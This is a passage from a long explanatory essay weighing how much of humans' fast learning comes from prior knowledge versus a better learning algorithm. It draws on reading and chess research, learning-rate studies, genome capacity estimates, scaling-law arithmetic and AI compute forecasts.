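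The time needed also depends on what people have to learn. In 2003, Philip Seymour and colleagues compared children learning to read in 14 European school systems. After a year of lessons, children in Finland and Greece could read nearly all the common words they were shown, while children in Scotland could read about a third. English spelling follows pronunciation much less closely than Finnish or Greek spelling does, so English-speaking children have many more exceptions to learn.

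### Older abilities behind reading and number

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that people learn to read by reusing brain circuits that evolved for other purposes, an idea he calls neuronal recycling. In readers of very different scripts, written words activate nearly the same small region of the left visual cortex. In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including 10 who had never learned to read and 22 who had learned as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly this region responded to writing. In people who couldn't read, it responded to faces and objects. Writing is too recent for a reading area to have evolved, so the region's consistent position suggests that the circuits there already suited the task.

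Reuse can also cause problems. The visual system tends to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps with recognizing cups but not with telling apart the letters b and d, which beginners often confuse. Other primates have similar visual abilities. In 2012, Jonathan Grainger and colleagues taught baboons to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings of letters, and the animals were right about 75% of the time. The baboons did not know what the words meant, but they could do a part of reading that seems distinctively human.

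A child also starts school knowing thousands of spoken words. The psychologist David Share argued in 1995 that this lets children teach themselves new written words as they read, because they can sound out an unfamiliar word and check the result against words they have heard.

Mathematics has much less prior knowledge to build on. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues tested the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words. The Mundurukú could compare and add large approximate quantities about as well as French adults, but they could not do exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, found that German children aged two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on tests of quantity, scoring 67% against the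 chimpanzees' 68%. An inherited sense of number that people share with apes can't explain why only people learn algebra.

Sutskever's premise therefore holds better for mathematics than for reading, and it may also hold for coding. In 2020, Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned programmers' brains as they read code. The code mainly activated a network also used for logic and arithmetic, and the language areas responded little. Programmers seem to rely on a general problem-solving system that evolved for other purposes.

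### Whether students differ in speed or in starting point

People often describe a student who finishes an exercise set early as a fast learner, when the student may simply have started ahead. In 2023, Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues tried to separate the two in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, in 27 sets of data from online courses, tutoring programs and educational games. The subjects included mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to college. For each student and each skill, they fitted a straight line:

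ln(p / (1 − p)) = start + rate × T

Here p is the probability of a correct first try and T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. The left side, the log odds, is 0 when p is 50%.

According to the summary in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), the typical student got 65% right at the first attempt, improved by 0.09 log odds with each attempt (about two percentage points at that level) and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and those at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the same percentiles for learning rate needed 8 and 7 attempts respectively.

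Later studies found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, studied more than 15,000 students who used mathematics software from the researchers' own company, Carnegie Learning. Across the middle half of students, learning rates varied by 4% to 26% of the average, depending on the topic. Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, found that college chemistry students who were weak in mathematics started behind but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

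Two objections weaken the finding. The software often stops drilling students once they have mastered a skill, so slower students may contribute long runs of attempts and quicker ones short runs. Learning curves also flatten with practice, so a line fitted to a long run is less steep than one fitted to a short run. Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to only the first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rate typically more than doubled, and the average rate rose. By a rough calculation from these new values, a student at the 25th percentile for learning speed would need about nine attempts to get from 65% to 80%, and a student at the 75th percentile about five. Starting knowledge still matters more, but by much less than the original analysis suggested.

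The model starts measuring learning at the first exercise, after students have read or heard an explanation, and treats what they learned from the explanation as starting knowledge. The mathematics educator Justin Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that a student who learns a lot from the explanation and needs few exercises can get the same learning rate as one who learns little from it and needs many. This is a serious gap because learning from an explanation may be the most sample-efficient thing people do.

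The figure of seven attempts also applies to narrow skills practised with good software. Students in the chemistry course had about 250 skills to learn, and each completed roughly 1,300 exercises in a semester. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* attributes their regular progress partly to favourable conditions such as active work and immediate feedback. Progress elsewhere can be slower. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) reports that Chinese pupils learning to produce a given pitch were right 66% of the time on the first attempt, 70% on the fifth and only 73% on the thirtieth.

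All these studies compare people with each other, so they can't show whether the human learning algorithm is better or worse than a machine's. They do show that a head start can easily be mistaken for faster learning, which is the ambiguity in Sutskever's example of the two students.

Chess shows how much prior knowledge can lie behind fast learning. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three players positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were in random places, the master did no better than the others. Later studies have found that masters keep a small advantage with random boards, though far less than with real positions. The master took in new positions quickly by recognizing familiar groups of pieces, much as players in Dubey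 and colleagues' game relied on familiar objects. Simon and Chase estimated that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions.

### What other people supply

Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on understanding the physical world and dealing with others. The tests, which included some on quantity, took each participant three to five hours. In one task, an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the participant then tried to solve it.

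| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, rather than a generally better intelligence. A generally better intelligence should have put the children ahead on the physical tasks too. But the tests measured what each participant could already do, not how quickly they improved, so they can't rule out that the children learned faster. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had caught up with them in about a quarter of the time. The demonstrators were human, although Herrmann and colleagues found no sign in earlier work that this had much effect. The demonstration task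 also had only three trials.

The children's lead in social learning may not be entirely inherited. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal that it develops in the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can explore on their own, but human babies can't move far, so they spend that year watching their caregivers and may pick up the habit of learning from others.

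Teaching makes a large difference even when learners get the same amount of practice. In 2004, David Klahr and Milena Nigam studied how 112 children in the third and fourth grades (about 8 to 10 years old) learned to change only one thing at a time when testing what makes a ball roll farther down a ramp. An experimenter showed half of them good and bad experiments and explained the difference. The others designed the same number of experiments by themselves, without feedback. About three-quarters of the taught children mastered the principle, compared with about a quarter of the others.

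*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 80 people, in ten chains of eight, played ten games much like those that EMPA played. Each person had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player, who could read it before and during play and edit it afterwards. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. By the eighth generation, a typical message had grown from two sentences to six.

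Over eight generations, the chains improved about as quickly as people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. After about 16 lives, a chain and a single player had usually got equally far. The final player in a chain had used only two of those lives, and would look remarkably sample-efficient to anyone who didn't know about the message, but earlier players had used the other 14. The comparison is loose, since the solo players came from a different recruitment site and earned different bonuses. Tessler and colleagues also found that only some kinds of message helped. Players did better after reading how the objects behaved or what to do, but extra length by itself made no difference.

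Mathematics works in the same way on a much larger scale. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, building on generations of earlier work, and teenagers now learn its basics in a school year from textbooks that leave out the failed attempts. Mathematicians have also improved the notation, so students can do long multiplication by following a few rules that would not work with Roman numerals.

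### Why a sentence can replace thousands of trials

Suppose a game rewards only one sequence of ten moves, with four options at each move. There are 4^10 possible sequences, or about a million. A player who tries them in random order will need about half a million attempts on average, since each failure rules out only one sequence. Identifying the right one takes log₂(4^10) = 20 bits of information. English text carries about 4 bits per token, so a sentence of five or six words, about the length of "Get the key, then the door", can carry that much.

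A short instruction can teach a lot only because the listener already knows a great deal. Someone who has never seen a key, or can't tell which block on the screen is the key, learns almost nothing from an instruction about it. Teaching and prior knowledge therefore multiply each other's effects, and much of the learning that seems to come from the teacher depends on the listener's inherited and acquired knowledge. People who read instructions before playing Atari games learned faster because they already knew enough to understand them.

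A learner can pick up a rule from one sentence but needs practice to become fluent. The people who knew exactly how the two-handed cursor worked still needed days of practice. A student can learn the rule for solving a quadratic equation in a minute and then spend weeks learning to apply it without mistakes. Students probably spend much of their 1,200 hours of school mathematics on this kind of practice.

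### What remains of Sutskever's argument

Evolution, earlier learning and teachers explain more of people's success at school subjects than Sutskever allows, but they don't easily explain why people can learn so many subjects. The same person can learn to read, play chess, balance chemical equations and write programs, and the visual system that Dehaene describes doesn't help with most of these. People can combine a few sentences of instruction with what they already know, even in subjects invented after their brains evolved. Whatever gives them this ability is a good candidate for part of the learning algorithm. Prior knowledge could still explain the ability, if what people learn in childhood is general enough to apply to any new subject.

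In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes a narrower version of the argument that is harder to explain away, because both learners already have a broad education. He compares their marginal sample efficiency, meaning how much data each needs to learn one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but in his view pretrained AI models do, because companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example solutions and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, has a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times and rewards the better attempts.

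A pretrained model can also learn a new language by reading about it, however. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model had seen almost no Kalamang in training. It translated from English into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but did clearly worse in the other direction. A developer can also give a model the documentation for a new programming language or for a mathematician's private notation. The model can learn from these documents, which a person would also need, without further training or help from professors.

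Seth Aycock and colleagues found later in 2024 that language models got most of their benefit from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar, which weakens the Kalamang result. For people, the explanations can save the most practice. Models have improved greatly since then, and the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can now work out rules and use them.

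Patel's hundreds of experts are also a poor measure of the minimum a model needs, because companies pay them to make a model dependable across a whole profession. A person who has just read the manual for a programming language isn't dependable either. People and models differ more clearly in what they retain. A programmer who learns a language this month still knows it next month and improves with use, but a model that learned it from documents has to reread them, or its own notes, in each new session unless its developers train it further. That further training is what takes the thousands of attempts.

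## How much the seven cases leave to the learning algorithm

No experiment has measured how much of people's learning speed comes from what they already know, but the seven cases offer two partial tests. One takes away a person's earlier experience or makes it useless, and the other gives a machine a similar start to see how quickly it learns.

| Case | What the learner already has | When that is missing or useless | A machine with a similar start | What remains unexplained |
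|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games | Years of seeing objects and playing games | Finishing took about eleven times as long | EMPA came within a factor of ten of people on 79 of 90 games, and GPT-6 Astra now takes fewer actions than the human baseline | How much of the newest models' speed comes from practice on similar games |
| Driving | About 16 years of seeing, moving and being near traffic | No test | No test | Almost everything |
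| Walking | A few inherited muscle patterns and a year of kicking, sitting and crawling | Infants had to learn their limits again in each new posture | Robots walked within 20 to 60 minutes, even from scratch | How toddlers learn to cope with varied ground, toys and people |
| New adult movements | Decades of controlling a body | Fast control of a mirrored cursor took days to develop | Pretrained robot models need from under an hour to 100 hours or more of demonstrations per task | How fast a robot model would adapt to an unfamiliar arm |
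| Recognising objects | An inherited visual system and months or years of looking | Newly sighted children could not at first match shapes they had felt to shapes they saw | A network trained on 132 hours of one child's video found objects well | How children form categories from so few labels |
| First language | Knowledge of objects and people, and expectations about names | Deaf adults who began signing after 12 still had trouble with complex verbs 30 years later | Models trained on 10 million words came within eight points of people on a grammar test but hardly beat chance at forming questions | Grammar and new words from so little speech |
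| Taught subjects | Speech, general problem-solving and earlier lessons | Chess masters lost most of their advantage when the pieces stood in random places | Pretrained models can work from a manual but must reread it in each session | How people keep a new skill after little practice |

Walking and games leave the least for a better human learning algorithm to explain. Language leaves more, because small models trained on about as much language as a child gets still lack abilities that five-year-olds have. We can conclude little from driving, since nobody has run either test.

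*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the evidence from games. Botos, Kumar and colleagues tested eight language models that reason before they answer on games of the same kind that EMPA played, and compared them with 32 people who had learned the games in a brain scanner. Both the models and the people saw only coloured objects and had to work out the rules. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while two reinforcement-learning agents that began from scratch, one of them EfficientZero V2, needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of the levels and the best model solved 65%.

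The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models' instructions included hints about how to discover rules, and people had only a minute per level. People were also better at using what they had learned. They typically needed 32 steps to win a level again, while the models needed 45 to 88, partly because some replayed their first winning route even after noting a shorter one. Still, broad pretraining removed most of a gap that agents trained from scratch could close only with far more play.

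### What the genome has room for

If evolution explains what remains, its contribution has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because there are four kinds, for a total of about 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base pair. Patel argues there that evolution can't have handed down anything like a pretrained model, because leading models take up terabytes, and the difference between the two figures doesn't affect that argument.

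In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) makes a similar calculation for the brain's wiring. He assumes 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections between them. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list them all many times over.

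Only part of the human genome seems to matter, too. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared the DNA of 240 mammals, estimated that evolution has conserved at least 10.7% of the human genome. That is about 80 megabytes, which includes the instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain.

The genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain, and short rules can specify a lot of wiring. Zador's simplest example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", specifies a grid of any size. The areas of the cortex that handle sight and sound have similar wiring, which suggests that evolution reused one general design.

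Such rules can also carry a useful prior. In the worked example in the first section, 90 bits of correct prior knowledge cut the number of examples from 1,447 to 199. Expectations such as "objects persist" or "food can cause sickness" need very little of the 80 megabytes, which is more than 600 million bits. Patel's argument therefore leaves room for a large saving from a compact inherited prior, but it rules out inherited facts on the scale of a language model's knowledge, because the 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information in a 40-trillion-token text collection are about 27,000 times the genome's capacity.

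Zador goes further, concluding that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. The evidence is good in some species. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own. But he also calls humans an outlier because of their long immaturity, and inherited burrowing behaviour is a poor model for how people learn subjects such as algebra.

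In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) modelled the bottleneck in artificial networks by using a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a larger one. They trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network it built, the rebuilt network recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any further training. A network that started from random connections reached about 98% after full training.

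The inherited connections gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. In a harder test with colour photographs, a compressed network began at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch, though some layers built for the photographs did speed up learning to read house numbers. These results are closer to those of the studies of school exercises, where students differed more in their starting points than in their speed.

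However, evolution can select for learning speed itself. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, let simulated networks learn a small task, chose the best learners as parents, and passed on the connections those parents had before learning. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before learning, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without that ancestry.

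The journal's assessment calls the evidence incomplete, and the experiment has two limits as a model of human learning. The networks needed fewer passes through the same data, which reduces computation but not the number of examples. They also learned the task their ancestors had been selected for, whereas people learn skills their ancestors were not selected for, such as chess and programming. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) and other work on the bottleneck avoid the second limit in principle by passing on rules for changing connections instead of the connections themselves. The 2021 paper treats this as meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

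### Rewards as an inheritance

Genes can also specify what a brain learns from. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network design and learning rules but have neglected training signals, the rewards and errors that drive learning. He builds on Byrnes's theory that the brain has two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little knowledge. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and sends the learning subsystem its rewards.

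Survival and reproduction would make poor rewards because they come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution gave animals rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. Simple built-in signals of this kind can greatly reduce the data an animal needs. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues in which an infant uses two built-in detectors to label ordinary scenes. One detects faces, and the other detects one thing making another move. The infant can label whatever does the moving as a likely hand. Because people tend to look towards hands, it can then learn which way someone is looking. Following an adult's gaze shows the child what the adult is attending to, which helps it learn what a word refers to.

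Rewards for novelty help in another way, by giving a learner something to learn from when the task offers no feedback, as in Private Eye, the Atari game where the from-scratch agents scored almost nothing. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. But it needed about 78 billion frames, or roughly 40 years of play, so a novelty reward alone does not let an agent learn from as little experience as a human needs.

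The biological evidence for Marblestone's view is indirect. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that evolution put detailed instructions there, but it would also fit a simpler explanation. These regions control temperature, hormones and breathing, which need specialised circuits whether or not the regions also guide learning in the cortex.

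Songbirds are a clearer example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The bird inherits the goal of copying a song and learns which song to copy. Marblestone accepts that many details of the wider theory remain untested.

If evolution's main contribution was a good learning procedure with good rewards, then evolution and a better learning algorithm are not competing explanations of fast human learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes likens the genome to the code that engineers write to train a game-playing program, a person's lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained program. Patel similarly suggests that evolution found the right settings and training signals, while the learning itself happens within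 a lifetime. On this account, evolution explains where a better human algorithm came from, but how much better it is remains open.

### Whether a larger brain needs less data

Another explanation is that the brain is bigger than AI models. It has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel estimates that the largest AI models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and a formula from AI research gives a limit on how much less.

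The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they then built:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. A/N^α is the size term and B/D^β is the data term.

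Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters therefore means about 1% fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α × (size term) = β × (data term)

So the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.

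Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to (1 + β/α) times its old value with no change in the loss. Cutting the data by a factor s multiplies the data term by s^β, so the largest possible cut satisfies s^β = 1 + β/α, or

s = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A, B, E and the size of the original model have dropped out. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, s is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely and that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, make s about 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore slightly too high.

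A brain-sized model would not reach even this limit. By the same formula, having 20 times as many parameters (100 trillion instead of 5 trillion) would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about four. That would shrink the smallest gap in the earlier table of words heard by age 18 from 50,000 times to about 12,500 times.

The formula describes the data it was fitted to, but there are good reasons not to trust it this far out. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and the predicted models grows. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that matched four published sets of results at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computation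 needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

The formula also works worst for models with many parameters and little text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five such models, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computation. A person who has taken in 200 million words has about two words for every million connections, a ratio 200,000 times smaller. If this pattern continued, a brain-sized model would save even less data than the formula predicts.

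Counting only words may understate how much data the brain gets per connection, however. If the 2.4 × 10^15 bits it receives from the eyes by the age of 12 count as data, it has received about 24 bits per connection. At 4 bits per token, that is six tokens per parameter, which is not far from the 20 or so in a balanced model.

A different formula changes the size of the limit but not its general scale. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that size and data interact, which the Chinchilla law does not allow. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

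L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Two models with the same loss must have the same sum inside the brackets, so k cancels and the limit is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β). The exponents differ, however, and the four fits give limits between about 2.6 and 8.6, while the Chinchilla law fitted to the same models gives limits between about 4 and 14. If people and models are assumed to reach the same loss, every version leaves a gap of thousands.

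That last condition is the weakest part of the argument. No person predicts web text in dozens of languages, including law, medicine and program code, as well as a leading model does. A learner that needs only a five-year-old's abilities may need far less data than the formula implies. The small language models, for example, matched Llama 2 on a grammar test after training on about 20,000 times less text. The formula shows that size alone can't make a current model learn everything it knows from the amount of text a person encounters, but it doesn't show how much text a model would need to learn only what a person knows.

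### Learning how to learn

The line between prior and algorithm blurs further because a learner can also acquire a better way of learning.

The psychologist Harry Harlow showed this with monkeys in 1949. He gave eight of them a long series of problems, each with two new objects. One object always had food under it, and the two swapped places at random. The monkeys got 50 trials on each of the first 32 problems and learned slowly, by trial and error. After more than 250 further problems, they chose correctly about 97% of the time on the second trial of a new problem. They could only guess on the first trial, but its result was enough to identify the object with food. If they had found food, they chose the same object again, and if not, they switched.

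The monkeys had learned the form of the problem, so with new objects they only had to find out which one hid the food. After roughly 3,800 trials, each monkey could do this from a single example. An observer who saw only this final stage might have credited the animal with a superb learning algorithm, while one who had watched every trial would have called the same ability prior knowledge.

Artificial networks can do the same. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with an internal memory on a simulated version of Harlow's task. When they then froze its connections, it still solved new problems after one trial. It learned each new problem through changes in its activity, an ability it had acquired slowly through ordinary reinforcement learning.

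In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019), Matthew Botvinick and colleagues drew on such results to argue that reinforcement learning is slow partly because it changes a network in small steps and partly because the network begins with few expectations. Slow learning across many related tasks can supply those expectations, which makes learning within one task fast. In-context learning, which language models acquire through slow pretraining, fits this description well.

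The evidence in people is less clear. In 2021, Ru-Yuan Zhang and colleagues had volunteers play either action video games or slower ones for dozens of hours, then gave both groups new perception and working-memory tasks. The action-game players improved faster on both kinds of task, and a second, preregistered study with more people confirmed this. Researchers still dispute how widely the benefits of action games extend. Toddlers who had learned names for made-up, shape-based categories later learned other words faster, and adults who had practised many rotations of a cursor adapted to a new one more quickly.

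Prior knowledge and the learning algorithm therefore partly overlap. Some of what looks like a powerful human algorithm at 17 may be learning strategies acquired since birth, and a machine might acquire similar ones from broad training. But learning to learn requires a starting algorithm. Harlow's monkeys must have had one before the first of their 3,800 trials, and with a better one they could have learned as much in fewer trials.

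### The remaining case for a better human algorithm

The best argument that people still have a better learning algorithm is Patel's comparison of marginal sample efficiency, because both learners in it start with a broad education.

In support, Patel mentions that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The argument is that rivals can copy a model's data by querying it but can't copy its maker's training tricks, so data must be driving progress. Even if that is right, it shows how today's models improve and is little evidence of how few examples a well-prepared model could learn from.

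A more direct test gives both learners a task that neither has met. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games with new or deliberately backward rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players got five or ten attempts at each game and had to work out the rules from the results.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts | Improvement per attempt |
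|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human players | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.3 |

The evidence is mixed on Li and colleagues' conclusion that the top people outperform the best agent. The best people reached a higher peak score and improved more per attempt, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored better on average. The researchers also chose the human groups by their best scores, which favours the people. Within a single session, leading models therefore already learn nearly as much from each additional attempt as good human players do, at least in text games.

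Without a record of earlier attempts, Kimi K3 gained almost nothing from experience and Claude Opus 5 got worse. Keeping the full record helped Kimi K3 more than summarising it into rules, because a wrong summary kept misleading later attempts. If the human algorithm has a large advantage, it is most likely that people can keep a new skill without rereading anything.

People may do this partly by learning a world model and practising inside it. Experiments on rats give some support for this. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same order while it sleeps, up to about 20 times faster than during the run. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs, and the rats then learned a maze more slowly. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses only attempts the model actually makes.

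The main reply is that this is not a mysterious advantage, because machines can also use extra computation in place of data. Several results bear it out:

- Text can be reread. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text.
- Many models can share one text. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion.
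- A model can practise in imagination. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and two colleagues described in 2025, learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It then practised inside that model, and sometimes obtained diamonds, a long and difficult task, without ever having played the real game in training.

These savings are real but limited. Four passes and a tenfold saving fall far short of a factor of thousands. *q0* (2026) notes that repeated passes stop improving a single model after a few rounds, so its method trains varied models on the same text and combines their predictions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of passes falls as models grow. Even with unlimited computation, the loss approaches a floor set by the text.

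Replay in the brain has an even tighter limit. A person who spent all eight hours of the night replaying the day at 20 times normal speed would get through 160 hours of experience, or ten passes through a 16-hour day. The true figure must be much lower because replay fills only a small part of sleep. The small language model that did best on grammar in 2023 went through its text more than 2,000 times. So if the brain gets much more from each experience than current models do, repetition can explain only a little of the difference. Imagined practice while awake could explain more, but nobody knows how much of it people do or how much they learn from it.

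The reply also depends on the brain doing far more computation on each experience than a language model does on each token. If it does, a machine could match human sample efficiency by using more computation. Byrnes believes that the brain's computation would fit on a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, people learn more from each experience without using more computation, which would be strong evidence of a better algorithm.

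## What this means for forecasts of sample-efficient AI

Forecasters often use the human brain to estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need, and the estimate depends on where human abilities come from. A lifetime's worth of computation might be enough if people learn most of what they know within their own lifetimes. But if they inherit most of it, a machine might have to repeat evolution, unless developers can supply that knowledge with less computation.

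### One lifetime or a billion years

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out both figures in a draft report on when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI explains that her method treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Computation is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

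For the lifetime estimate, Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. She expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains, so she put the likely requirement in 2020 at about 10^28 and thought better methods might eventually lower it to 10^26.

For the evolution estimate, she assumed that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 operations a second, for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. That gives 10^41 operations, which better methods might lower to 10^36. She gave this estimate a weight of 10% and the lifetime estimate only 5%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates for neural networks as large as the brain, and her median date was around 2050.

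In December 2026, Anthropic published a statement by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only most of them.

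Those models used at most 100 times Cotra's raw figure for a human lifetime, and less than a hundredth of her adjusted one. Evolution's 10^41 is a million billion times what the models used. Developers have therefore made a lot of progress without repeating evolution, partly because their models got some prior knowledge second-hand, from text by people who had already inherited and acquired a great deal of it.

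The lifetime yardstick also measures only computation, so a model can come within a factor of 100 of a human lifetime's computation while using tens of thousands of times as much language. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. In a balanced model, with about 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations are enough for roughly 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. That is 90,000 times the 200 million words that Patel allows a person. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can train on even more text with the same computation.

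Cotra's method has held up better than her predicted date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the current AI boom, but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Whether a gaming card could be enough

Byrnes takes the lifetime idea much further than Cotra did. In 2025 he guessed that an AI with human ability and human speed would need about one consumer gaming card to run and to train from scratch. He argues that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts almost empty, with a design simple enough to fit in the genome. The same design later let people invent farming and rockets, which evolution never selected for. He expects researchers to find something similar and thinks it would need a thousandth of the computation that language models used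 in 2022.

A top gaming card does roughly 10^14 operations a second. Over 18 years that comes to 5.7 × 10^22 operations, about 1,800 times less than 10^26. One card working at human speed would take 18 years to gain 18 years of experience, but Byrnes expects developers to run the training in parallel and finish in a couple of weeks. Finishing in two weeks would take about 470 cards if the work split perfectly. He estimates that the new method would go from looking irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in two years or less.

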